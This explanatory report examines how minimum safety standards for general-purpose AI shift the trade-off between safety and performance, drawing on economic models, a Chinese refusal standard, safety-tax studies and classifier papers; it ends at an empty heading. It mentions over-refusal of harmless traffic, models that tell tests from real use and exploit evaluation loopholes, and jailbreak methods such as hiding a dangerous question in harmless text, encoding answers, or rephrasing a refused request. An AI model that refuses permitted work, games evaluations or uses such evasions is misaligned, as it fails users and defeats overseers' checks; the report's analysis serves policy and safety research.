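# How a minimum safety standard changes the trade-off between safety and performance in general-purpose AI

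## What a minimum safety standard is

A minimum safety standard for artificial intelligence is a rule that forbids a developer from releasing a model that falls below a set level of safety. This report covers standards for general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are familiar examples. Making a model safer takes money and time, and sometimes makes the model less useful. A minimum standard can therefore change both how good a product a developer can build and how good a product it finds worth building.

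*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a Chinese standard of this type with explicit pass marks. It has been in force since 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. A company offering such a service compiles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks, and at least 500 on sensitive but legitimate subjects (history, religion, health) that the model should answer. A tester then draws at least 300 questions at random from each set. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

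The standard is formally a recommendation, and these percentages are in an appendix of reference methods. But according to a commercial guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, they work in practice as pass/fail criteria when a company files its service with the Chinese internet regulator.

The limit on mistaken refusals is needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous questions but be useless to its users. The risks listed by the Chinese agencies include promotion of terrorism, gender discrimination, and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Any safety standard enforces its writers' idea of harm, and people who agree that a standard is needed may disagree considerably about what counts as harm.

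### The basic terms

Safety is how well a model avoids causing harm, and performance is how well it does what its users want. A ladder's performance might be how light it is, and its safety how much weight it holds before it bends. In the formal models, performance is α and safety is β.

A minimum safety standard, or safety floor, is the lowest level of safety that a rule allows, written θ. Whether the floor is binding depends on the firm as well as the rule. Suppose a law requires every ladder to hold at least 150 kg. The floor is binding for a maker who would otherwise have sold a ladder that holds only 120 kg, and who now has to thicken the rails. It is slack for a maker who would have built a ladder that holds 180 kg anyway.

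If the careful maker keeps selling its 180 kg ladder under the new law, it over-complies, meaning that it chooses more safety than the floor requires. But once buyers take the legal mark as good enough, the 180 kg ladder may no longer be profitable, and the maker may switch to a 150 kg one. So a slack floor, one below what the firm would have chosen without the rule, does not guarantee that the firm will over-comply once the rule is in place.

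The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. For the ladder, it is the extra aluminium, which makes a strong ladder heavier and more expensive. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an AI example. Its safeguards pass queries on some topics, including cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. Users who make those requests get the weaker model's answer, and that loss of performance is part of the tax.

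### Safety as a single number

To draw a minimum standard as a single line, a theorist has to treat safety as one quantity. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) explicitly represent safety as "a single scalar" that covers physical harm, psychological harm, threats to civil liberties and other harms, and that firms raise by investing. This makes the analysis much clearer, but it also hides several things that a regulator would want to know.

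A minimum safety standard may cover only some kinds of harm. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. A refusal test like the Chinese one is mainly relevant to malicious use. It gives little information about whether an agent will make a damaging mistake during a legitimate task, and none about effects on jobs. When a single score covers several kinds of harm, a developer can raise it by working on whichever kind is easiest to reduce.

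Averages have the same weakness within a single test. Under the Chinese standard, a set of 500 questions may contain only 20 on a given risk, so a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model can fail 15 of the 300 and still pass. A model that answered every question about promoting terrorism, but refused all the others it should, would score about 96% and pass.

A model's safety score also depends on the setting in which it is tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model in September, gives results for the same weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) in two settings. Through the bare programming interface, with no standing instructions from Anthropic, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests. In the claude.ai chat application, which adds such instructions before each conversation,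 it did so for 99.53%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. The earlier Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the bare interface, at 96.34%, but lower in the application, at 98.54%. Which model is safer therefore depends on where it runs. If a regulator set a 95% floor on this test, Fable 5.1 would pass in the application and fail on the bare interface, where it would miss the floor by less than the test's margin of error of 0.73 points.

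Conversation length makes an even larger difference. On child safety, again through the bare interface, Anthropic found harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful requests, but appropriate behaviour throughout in only 84% of longer conversations. The two tests are graded differently, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of length, but it is large enough that a minimum standard for single requests alone would miss most of the problem.

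The one-number models can still be useful. They are most trustworthy when one kind of harm dominates or when the same work reduces several kinds at once, and less trustworthy when a developer can trade one kind of harm against another.

### Outcome standards and process standards

An outcome standard sets a level of safety that the model must reach, while a process standard sets steps that the firm must take. For example, a restaurant inspector applies an outcome standard by counting bacteria on the counter, and a process standard by checking that the staff have signed the cleaning log.

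The Chinese standard sets requirements for both outcomes and procedures. The 95% refusal rate is an outcome, but the company must also train and examine the people who label its training data, have different people label and review any one task, and run regular security audits of its code. The reference methods add a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The assessor checks most of these steps by reading documents and records, not by examining the model's behaviour.

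Process rules are common elsewhere. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British rules for online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. It finds much the same routine in all of them: the firm identifies risks, puts safeguards in place, monitors for failures and corrects them. Where AI controls a physical machine, the paper notes, regulators rely more on testing before use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, provides for what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle.

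An outcome standard leaves the method to the firm, so a developer that finds a cheaper way to reach 95% keeps the saving. But it needs a test that measures the right thing, and Bengio and colleagues report that such tests have become harder to run because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A process standard can operate where nobody has a good test, but a firm can complete every step and still release an unsafe model. Reed and colleagues are doubtful about process rules for AI agents in particular, since a firm that cannot foresee what an agent will do has trouble listing the risks.

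The standard in the formal models is almost always an outcome standard, because θ is a level of β. A process rule fits these models only loosely, because it adds a definite cost but an uncertain amount of safety. The models' conclusions about floors apply to process rules only to the extent that the required steps make the AI model safer.

### How a floor differs from a fine, a ban and a speed limit

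A floor bars a firm from selling below θ, whereas a fine or liability for damage lets it choose any level of safety and pay for the consequences. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) similarly distinguishes safety rules that apply in advance from liability that follows an accident. Its model contains both kinds of pressure, since accidents cost firms money whether or not a floor exists. In practice, a floor with a small penalty works much like a fine, because a firm can pay the penalty and keep selling below θ. Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties, so in their model no firm sells below the floor.

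A ban removes a product however safe it is. A safety floor that no developer can yet reach has the same effect, but only until methods improve. A cap on development speed limits how fast performance may grow, also regardless of safety, whereas a developer that meets a safety floor may improve performance as fast as it likes. The ladder trade could similarly face a charge for every broken leg, a ban on ladders over ten metres, or a rule that each year's longest ladder may exceed last year's by at most half a metre. Each would change the ladders on sale differently from the 150 kg rule.

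### The firms in the chain

A general-purpose model usually passes through several firms before it reaches the public. The developer builds it, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use and sells the result. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to handle customer relations. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Benjamin Laufer, writing in Fast Company Middle East, gives the example of a company that builds a clinical-notes application on another developer's model.

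According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limits and typical failures of their models but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm happens. A regulator therefore has to decide which firms' work the minimum standard applies to. Laufer and colleagues give each firm its own minimum standard, because a developer that expects the downstream firm to meet a standard may change how much safety work it does itself.

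### What is possible and what firms choose

A minimum safety standard raises two separate questions about performance. The first is how well a model can perform while meeting the standard. The second is what level of performance a firm will choose.

Suppose a developer with a fixed budget can reach performance 10 at safety 1, 9 at safety 2, and 7 at safety 3, in arbitrary units. These pairs lie on its performance frontier, which is the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety with given methods and resources. Without a standard, the developer picks safety 2 because its customers will pay for some safety. A minimum standard of safety 2 lowers the highest performance it could reach from 10 to 9, but doesn't change its product, which already performs at 9. A minimum standard of safety 3 lowers the highest reachable performance to 7. Depending on costs and revenue, the developer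 may then accept 7, spend more to recover some of the lost performance, or withdraw the product because a model at 7 would not cover its costs.

The firm chooses the α and β that maximize its revenue minus its costs, subject to β ≥ θ. Laufer and colleagues allow a firm to abstain when every permitted option would lose money, and Tsoy warns that strict regulation might drive the model developer out of the market. The costs of safety and performance may not simply add up, because work on safety can make work on performance cheaper or more expensive.

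Firms also make such choices with a finished model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. Both the stricter and the looser safeguards were technically available all along, so no one could have predicted the change from the frontier alone.

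When several firms are involved, each firm's best choice depends on what the others do, so theorists look for an equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each party, from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. For example, spectators at a football match are in equilibrium when they are all standing. Anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, even though everyone would see just as well and be more comfortable if they all sat.

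Laufer and colleagues find a similar problem between the model developer and the downstream firm. Without regulation, both could earn more if each did somewhat more safety work. An agreement to do so would not hold, because the downstream firm moves last and earns more by doing less than it agreed to once the developer has done its share. In their model, suitable minimum standards for both firms prevent this, raising both firms' profits and making the product safer.

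## How a floor changes the performance a developer can reach

A floor removes part of a developer's performance frontier without moving the rest. In the earlier example, a floor at safety 3 rules out the products that perform at 10 and 9, but the developer can still reach 7 at safety 3, as it could before the rule. The floor doesn't give the developer the better method or bigger budget it would need to reach 8 at safety 3.

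A floor only removes options, so it cannot raise the highest performance a developer can reach. It can still raise the performance the developer chooses, because firms rarely build the best product they can. For example, a ladder maker could use carbon fibre but sells aluminium ladders because few customers would pay the difference. If a safety rule makes performance cheaper to improve, a firm may move to a better-performing product that it could have made before but had no reason to.

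Safety and performance can rise together across different developers' models even when each developer faces a trade-off, because a developer with more computing power and better researchers can do well on both. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents, reports a correlation of 0.94 between models' security and their success at ordinary tasks, and concludes that safety and usefulness are not traded off. But it compares points that different developers chose on different frontiers. When researchers vary the training of agents within one experiment, the correlation can be negative. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a negative correlation between safety and helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once only gave another point on the same line. Even that line may lie inside the true frontier, since some models that supplied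 the training data scored highly on both.

### A developer that can spend more

What a floor does to the chosen performance depends largely on how safety work affects the cost of performance work. Laufer and colleagues represent this with one number, the cost interaction c. Their paper is about two firms that share revenue, but a version with a single developer that keeps all the revenue is enough to show the effect. With every other coefficient set to 1, this developer's profit is

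α + β − (α² + 2cαβ + β²)

The first two terms are revenue, with each unit of performance α and each unit of safety β bringing in 1. The bracket holds the costs, and the squared terms make each further improvement cost more than the last. If c is positive, safety work makes performance more expensive, and Laufer and colleagues call the two interfering. If c is negative, safety work makes performance cheaper, and the two are complementary. At c = 0 they are separable. The useful range of c is from −1 to 1, because below −1 some combinations of safety and performance would have a negative cost, and above 1 the developer would work on only one of the two.

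The developer improves performance until its marginal cost, 2α + 2cβ, equals its marginal revenue of 1, which gives α = ½ − cβ. The same reasoning for safety gives β = ½ − cα. Without a floor, both equations hold, so α = β = 1/(2(1 + c)). Under a binding floor, the developer sets safety exactly at θ, because any more would add more cost than revenue. The equation for performance still holds, so α = ½ − cθ.

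The table shows what happens when a regulator sets the floor 20% above the safety level that the developer would have chosen.

| Cost interaction c | Performance and safety without a floor | Floor θ | Performance with the floor | Profit without and with the floor | Floor at which the firm withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (interfering) | 0.333 each | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.333, 0.330 | 1.00 |
| 0 (separable) | 0.5 each | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50, 0.49 | 1.21 |
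| −0.5 (complementary) | 1 each | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.00, 0.97 | 2.15 |

When c = 0, performance stays at 0.5. The extra safety costs money but doesn't change what the next bit of performance costs or earns, so the developer has no reason to build a worse product. It raises its total spending from 0.50 to 0.61 and accepts a lower profit. Checking the identity of customers who ask for access to a model might be roughly like this, since it takes staff time but doesn't change the model.

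When c = 0.5, the additional safety makes every improvement in performance more expensive, so the developer makes fewer of them and performance falls by 10%. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions might make it harder to train the model to answer a student's chemistry questions well.

When c = −0.5, the floor raises performance by 10%. For example, a coding agent that has learned to check before it deletes files is safer, and it may also be easier to turn into an agent that finishes long tasks. The developer could have chosen this point without the rule, but didn't because the last stretch of safety work costs more than it brings in, even after the saving on performance. A floor can therefore improve both safety and performance while reducing the developer's profit, which here falls from 1 to 0.97.

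Profit falls by only 1% to 3% in all three cases, because a firm loses little by moving a short way from its most profitable choice. In this model the loss grows with the square of the distance, so a floor twice as far above the unregulated level reduces profit by four times as much.

These figures assume that customers pay as much for a unit of safety as for a unit of performance. Suppose they pay only 0.3 for a unit of safety, and c = 0.5. A little safety work would bring in 0.3 per unit but add 0.5 per unit to the cost of performance, so the unregulated developer does none, and any floor above zero is binding. Laufer and colleagues' general condition implies that, at these prices, the developer works on both safety and performance only if c is below 0.3. A floor of 0.2 lowers performance from 0.5 to 0.4 and profit from 0.25 to 0.18.

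The model also leaves out how safety may increase demand for performance. People may use a capable AI system more when they trust it, but the model simply adds the revenue from safety to the revenue from performance. Including this effect as an extra revenue term kαβ is equivalent to lowering c by k/2. A floor can therefore raise performance even when safety work makes performance somewhat more expensive to build, if customers care enough about having both.

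In their own simulations with two firms, Laufer and colleagues find the same general pattern, with investment in performance falling as the cost interaction rises. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) offers some older evidence from outside AI on how pressure for safety affects innovation. It studied American manufacturers' expected costs from lawsuits over unsafe products and found that low to moderate liability costs increased product innovation, while very high ones reduced it. At the sample average, liability raised research and development intensity by 15%. I would not apply that figure to language models, because liability differs from a floor and manufacturers differ from AI labs. But the pattern is similar to the complementary case in the table, in which performance rises with the floor until the firm gives up.

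### When the firm withdraws

A developer leaves the market when even its best permitted product would lose money. When c = 0, performance contributes 0.25 to profit whatever the floor is, and safety contributes θ − θ², which is negative once θ exceeds 1. The profit on performance covers the loss on safety until θ reaches (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, and above that the developer withdraws.

A regulator who raised this floor step by step and watched only performance would get no warning that the firm was about to leave, because performance would stay at 0.5 until the product disappeared. Profit is the better indicator, since it falls steadily beforehand. When c = 0.5, by contrast, the regulator would see performance fall with each increase in the floor and reach zero just as the firm leaves.

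The exit point also depends on the firm's size. A developer that earns half as much per unit of safety and performance, at the same costs, would withdraw at a floor of about 0.60. A floor of 0.6 therefore eliminates nearly all of the smaller developer's profit, while reducing the larger one's by 2%. Fixed compliance costs also lower the exit point. If compliance requires an audit that costs 0.2 regardless of the safety level, the larger developer's exit point drops from 1.21 to 1.05, although its performance up to that point is unchanged.

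### A developer that cannot spend more

So far the developer has been free to spend more money on extra safety. Suppose instead that its budget is fixed at 0.5, the amount it spent without a floor when c = 0. Its frontier is then the quarter circle α² + β² = 0.5, and without a floor it again chooses 0.5 each of safety and performance. A floor of 0.6 leaves 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14 of the budget for performance, which gives a performance level of √0.14, or about 0.37. Performance falls by about a quarter because safety and performance share a fixed budget, even though safety work still has no effect on the cost of performance work. Each further increase of the same size in the floor reduces performance by more. A floor of 0.7 cuts performance to 0.1, and the developer cannot afford to meet a floor just above 0.707.

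Even when the cost interaction is negative, a safety floor can lower the performance a developer reaches. With c = −0.5, the unregulated developer spends 1 and reaches 1 on both measures. If its budget stays at 1, a floor of 1.1 lowers performance to about 0.85, and the developer can't meet a floor of 1.2. The unregulated developer was already making full use of the saving from doing both kinds of work together, so any further safety must lower performance.

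Which case is closer to reality depends mostly on how long a company has to adjust. Over a year or two, an AI company can hire researchers and rent more computing power. In the weeks before a release, it has a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips, so the quarter circle is the better description. The same floor should therefore reduce performance more if it takes effect at short notice.

### A conflict that unlimited data leaves in place

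Spending more money can't resolve every conflict between safety and performance, because sometimes the most useful answer to a question and the safest answer are different, and a model can give only one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) derives a performance frontier for this situation from a regression model of learning, in which a developer fits a formula to examples.

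In the paper's model, each input has a most useful output and a safest output. The developer labels a share of its training examples with the useful outputs and the rest with the safe ones, then fits a single linear model to the mixture. Suppose the most useful output for some input is 10 and the safest is 9. With unlimited data and equal shares, the trained model outputs 9.5. That is 0.5 away from each target, and the paper measures loss as squared error, so the performance loss and the safety loss are both 0.25.

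The conflict between the goals, L*, is the average squared distance between the two ideal outputs, which is 1 in this example. If τ is the largest safety loss that the developer may have, the lowest performance loss it can reach with unlimited data is

(√L* − √min(L*, τ))²

A lower τ is a stricter standard, so it corresponds to a higher floor. With L* = 1:

- At τ = 1 the performance loss is 0. The developer can train only on useful outputs.
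- At τ = 0.25 the loss is 0.25, which is the case of equal shares.
- At τ = 0.04 the loss is 0.64. Only a fifth of the labels can be useful ones, and the model's output in the example is 9.2.

The paper's theorems assume that at least half of the labels can be useful ones, so τ = 0.25 is the strictest value they cover. The figure for τ = 0.04 follows from the same algebra.

The first improvements in safety barely reduce performance. Tightening τ from 1 to 0.81 adds only 0.01 to the performance loss, because a small step away from the ideal output produces a tiny squared error. Tightening it from 0.25 to 0.04 reduces the safety loss by a similar amount but adds 0.39 to the performance loss. The performance loss also depends heavily on the size of the conflict. If L* were 0.5 instead of 1, a standard of τ = 0.25 would lead to a performance loss of about 0.04 instead of 0.25.

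### Entrants that face a looser standard

Jagadeesan and colleagues use this frontier to work out how much data a new company needs to match an established one. They assume that the established company faces a stricter safety constraint, because regulators and the public watch large companies more closely. Because of that constraint, the established company loses some performance that even unlimited data can't recover. A new company with no safety constraint trains only on useful outputs, so it can match the established company with a finite amount of data.

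The amount of data the entrant needs depends strongly on the incumbent's standard. With a rate of learning that other researchers estimated for language models, tightening the incumbent's τ from 0.49 to 0.25 (again with L* = 1) reduces that amount to roughly a twentieth. The figure is only rough because the theorem does not specify constant factors.

When the incumbent's data is also finite, the entrant's advantage depends on how much the incumbent has. If the incumbent has little data, the entrant needs about as much. In a middle range, the amount the entrant needs grows with the 0.75 power of the incumbent's data, so when the incumbent doubles its data, the entrant needs only 1.7 times as much as before. Beyond that range, the amount the entrant needs stops growing. The incumbent learns more slowly because the safe labels act like noise in its performance training, so it has to fit the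 data more cautiously.

The advantage shrinks quickly when the entrant faces a standard of its own. Let D be the gap between the performance losses that the two standards would impose with unlimited data. Halving D multiplies the amount of data the entrant needs by almost 8 when D is large and by about 15 when D is smaller. If both companies face the same standard, D is zero and no finite amount of data lets the entrant match an incumbent with unlimited data. A floor that applies only to large developers therefore helps new companies enter, but they compete by selling less safe models, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom on safety.

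I find the direction of these results more credible than the exponents.

The model is linear and assumes that every user picks the company with the best overall performance. It also assumes a conflict between safety and performance, because it gives each input two ideal outputs and fits one formula to both. Some safety goals don't have this form. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of a model that has to work well for several groups of people. If one model can be perfect for all of them, an incumbent with unlimited data loses nothing by meeting the standard. A large language model can also treat different inputs very differently, refusing a request for a poison while answering one for a recipe. The conflict remains for inputs where the same words call for two different answers.

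### Whether some conflicts are unavoidable

Such inputs are common when a model has no information about who is asking. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked what a hostile coworker might do, so that they could prepare, it listed tactics with examples. Someone who wants to upset a coworker can get these tactics by asking the second question.

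A cleverer answer might help the honest user without helping the other. To find out whether one always exists, Mattsson and colleagues model a defender and an attacker who are in a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one gains the other loses. An AI gives advice that both can read. They prove that, across nearly all games of this type, three things can't hold together:

- The advice always enables the defender to work out her best strategy.
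- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
- Both receive the same advice, with everything needed to interpret it.

The proof has two steps. If the advice is enough for the defender to find her best strategy, it is enough for the attacker to find it too, because the theorem assumes that he can compute at least as much as she can. And once he has her best strategy, he can get his own by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier than starting from nothing. A burglar who has seen the ideal patrol plan has most of what he needs to plan the break-in. (That starting from nothing is really harder is a standard conjecture in computer science, and without it the attacker would need no advice in the first place.)

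It is striking that even the second condition fails, since it requires only one game in which the attacker falls short. But the first condition is very demanding. If the AI may give less than complete help, the outlook is better, and holding back can even benefit the defender. In one of the paper's examples, four situations are equally likely. Knowing the situation lets the defender win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, each side wins half the time. If it reveals the situation only when this favours the defender, she wins those two cases and half of the rest, or 75% overall. The more cautious AI is therefore also the more useful one in this game. However, finding the best policy of this kind can be very hard, even in a restricted class of security games.

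The theorem shows that some conflict is unavoidable under its assumptions, but not how large the trade-off is or how many real requests it affects. Those assumptions are far from ordinary use. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that most conversations with a chatbot aren't zero-sum; they chose zero-sum games because helpfulness and harmfulness can be defined precisely in them. The AI in their model also has no limits on what it can compute.

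Another limit comes from the feedback developers use in training. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) derives a minimum error that more data doesn't reduce when the complexity of the values to be learned and the capacity of the feedback channel stay fixed. Under those conditions, more ratings of the same kind would not be enough to make a model both safe and useful, though more informative feedback might be. The bound depends on an assumption that has to be checked for each task.

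Developers can avoid the impossibility theorem by finding out who is asking, which removes its third condition. Mattsson and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict some frontier models to approved users, at least at first. A model could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer easily, although a patient attacker can invent a story. In the regression model, this amounts to lowering L*, because a nurse's question about a lethal dose and a poisoner's are no longer the same input once the model has information about who is asking. The alternative is to give everyone slightly worse advice, and Mattsson and colleagues note that competition discourages developers from accepting this "safety tax". The tax is hard to avoid if every model must meet the floor for anonymous users, but a floor that takes vetting into account lets a developer keep more of the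 performance for approved users.

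## What safety measures cost current models in performance

The frontiers in the previous section came from formulas and invented numbers. Researchers and AI companies have measured four actual drawbacks of safety measures: capability lost in safety training, refusals of harmless requests, extra computing at each use, and delay before release. A developer can often trade one for another. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers built a narrower block. A low figure for one drawback may therefore only mean that the developer accepted more of another.

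### Capability lost in training

Early evidence of an alignment tax came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the language model GPT-3 on people's judgements of its answers so that it would give more answers they preferred. The new models did worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, and people liked the answers just as much.

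Much of the original loss therefore came from the training recipe. It's also unclear how much of the loss came from making the models safer, because the same training taught them to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues note that public tests of this kind don't reflect how customers use the models, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean lower performance in the sense of α.

A much larger loss appeared in 2025, in models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had built from the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. In one version, DirectRefusal, the example reasoning was a single fixed sentence saying that the model should not answer. In the other, SafeChain,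 the examples contained long reasoning about the request before the refusal.

| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

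DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point for each point it took off the harmful-answer rate, and DirectRefusal lowered it by about half a point. Going from SafeChain to DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by almost 0.8 of a point for each further point taken off the harmful-answer rate. Jagadeesan and colleagues' frontier has the same general shape, with the last improvements in safety reducing performance the most. But these are only three results from different training recipes, and a better recipe might improve on all of them. Also, one of the three reasoning tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems but makes up a third of the average.

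Results were uneven for two other reasoning models built from the same chat model. On a DeepSeek model, SafeChain lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a model called LIMO, it lowered the GPQA score by eight points, yet harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These figures are probably higher than a careful developer would see. Huang and colleagues trained on harmful questions alone, without the mixing that had reduced the loss for GPT-3. They also trained the model only to imitate examples, and caution that the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. SafeChain reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, but they used only a small subset of that data, which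 may explain part of the disagreement. The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors.

Researchers have since tried several fixes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some, including freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning and taking the safety examples from an existing reasoning model. The second fits Huang and colleagues' guess that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method from November that first teaches the model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning on moderately difficult questions, with rewards that can be checked automatically. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies had reduced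 the loss but not removed it.

The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out a tax of zero before anyone has measured it. *SAVeR²* defines it more usefully as the fall in a model's reasoning score compared with the same model before safety training, so the tax is zero if the score doesn't fall. This definition still leaves out how much the training improved safety, so the LIMO result and a safety success with little performance loss could have the same tax.

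### Safer answers in place of refusals

A plain refusal gives the user no help, even when most of a useful answer would have been harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously trained models to answer or refuse based on the request. It now scores the answer, penalising unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewarding help, including indirect help such as pointing to a safe alternative. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might get a list and a warning but no quantities.

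OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3. The models became safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The remaining failures became less severe, and the models became substantially more helpful. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

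In both comparisons, however, the baseline was a model trained to refuse. The result shows that refusal training had left the developer inside its frontier, with room to improve on both measures. It doesn't show that a model can be made safe without performing worse than one with no safety training. Better answers also can't remove the conflict that Mattsson and colleagues proved for anonymous users, because a partial answer still helps an honest user less than a full one would.

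### Classifiers and the computing they need

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and guard it with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The developer pays for the extra computing, and users sometimes find harmless requests or answers blocked.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers for Anthropic on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too many refusals for a commercial product.

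An improved version of the classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The drop in refusals from 44% to 0.38% overstates the progress because the later version guarded against fewer dangers. With the original, broader list, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still a large improvement. However, no human attackers had targeted the new version.

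A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two ways around the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a dangerous question through harmless text, or have the model answer in a code that made no sense without the question. The team first built a classifier that reads the question and answer together, which worked better but needed 50% more computing. They then put a classifier that needed less computing in front of it, which passed on only about 10% of traffic.

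In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. By the paper's estimates for one open model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic per word fragment than even a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for a second check.

| System | Computing, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
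|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as Sharma and colleagues found for the improved version, the final system adds less than 1%.

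The evidence for the other two improvements, fewer refusals and better security, is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the previous design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and one in 198,000 queries to the new one. With only one discovery, the new system's true rate could still be higher than the old one's.

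Classifiers also reduce the model's performance for attackers, who have to disguise their questions and the model's answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. The wide gap between the two suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

Of the studies covered here, only Cunningham and colleagues trace a full trade-off curve. They varied how readily the probe called in the second classifier and measured how many stored attacks got through at each level of computation, with mistaken refusals held at 0.1%. On that data, the combination stopped more attacks than the second classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation. Sharma and colleagues show that larger classifiers catch more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms, so the frontier moves outwards as classifiers grow.

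To predict how a minimum safety standard would affect performance, however, a regulator would need a curve showing how a single model's usefulness changes with its safety. Neither paper provides one. Huang and colleagues compare a few separately trained models, and OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 has only two points.

### Why a small average can hide a large cost

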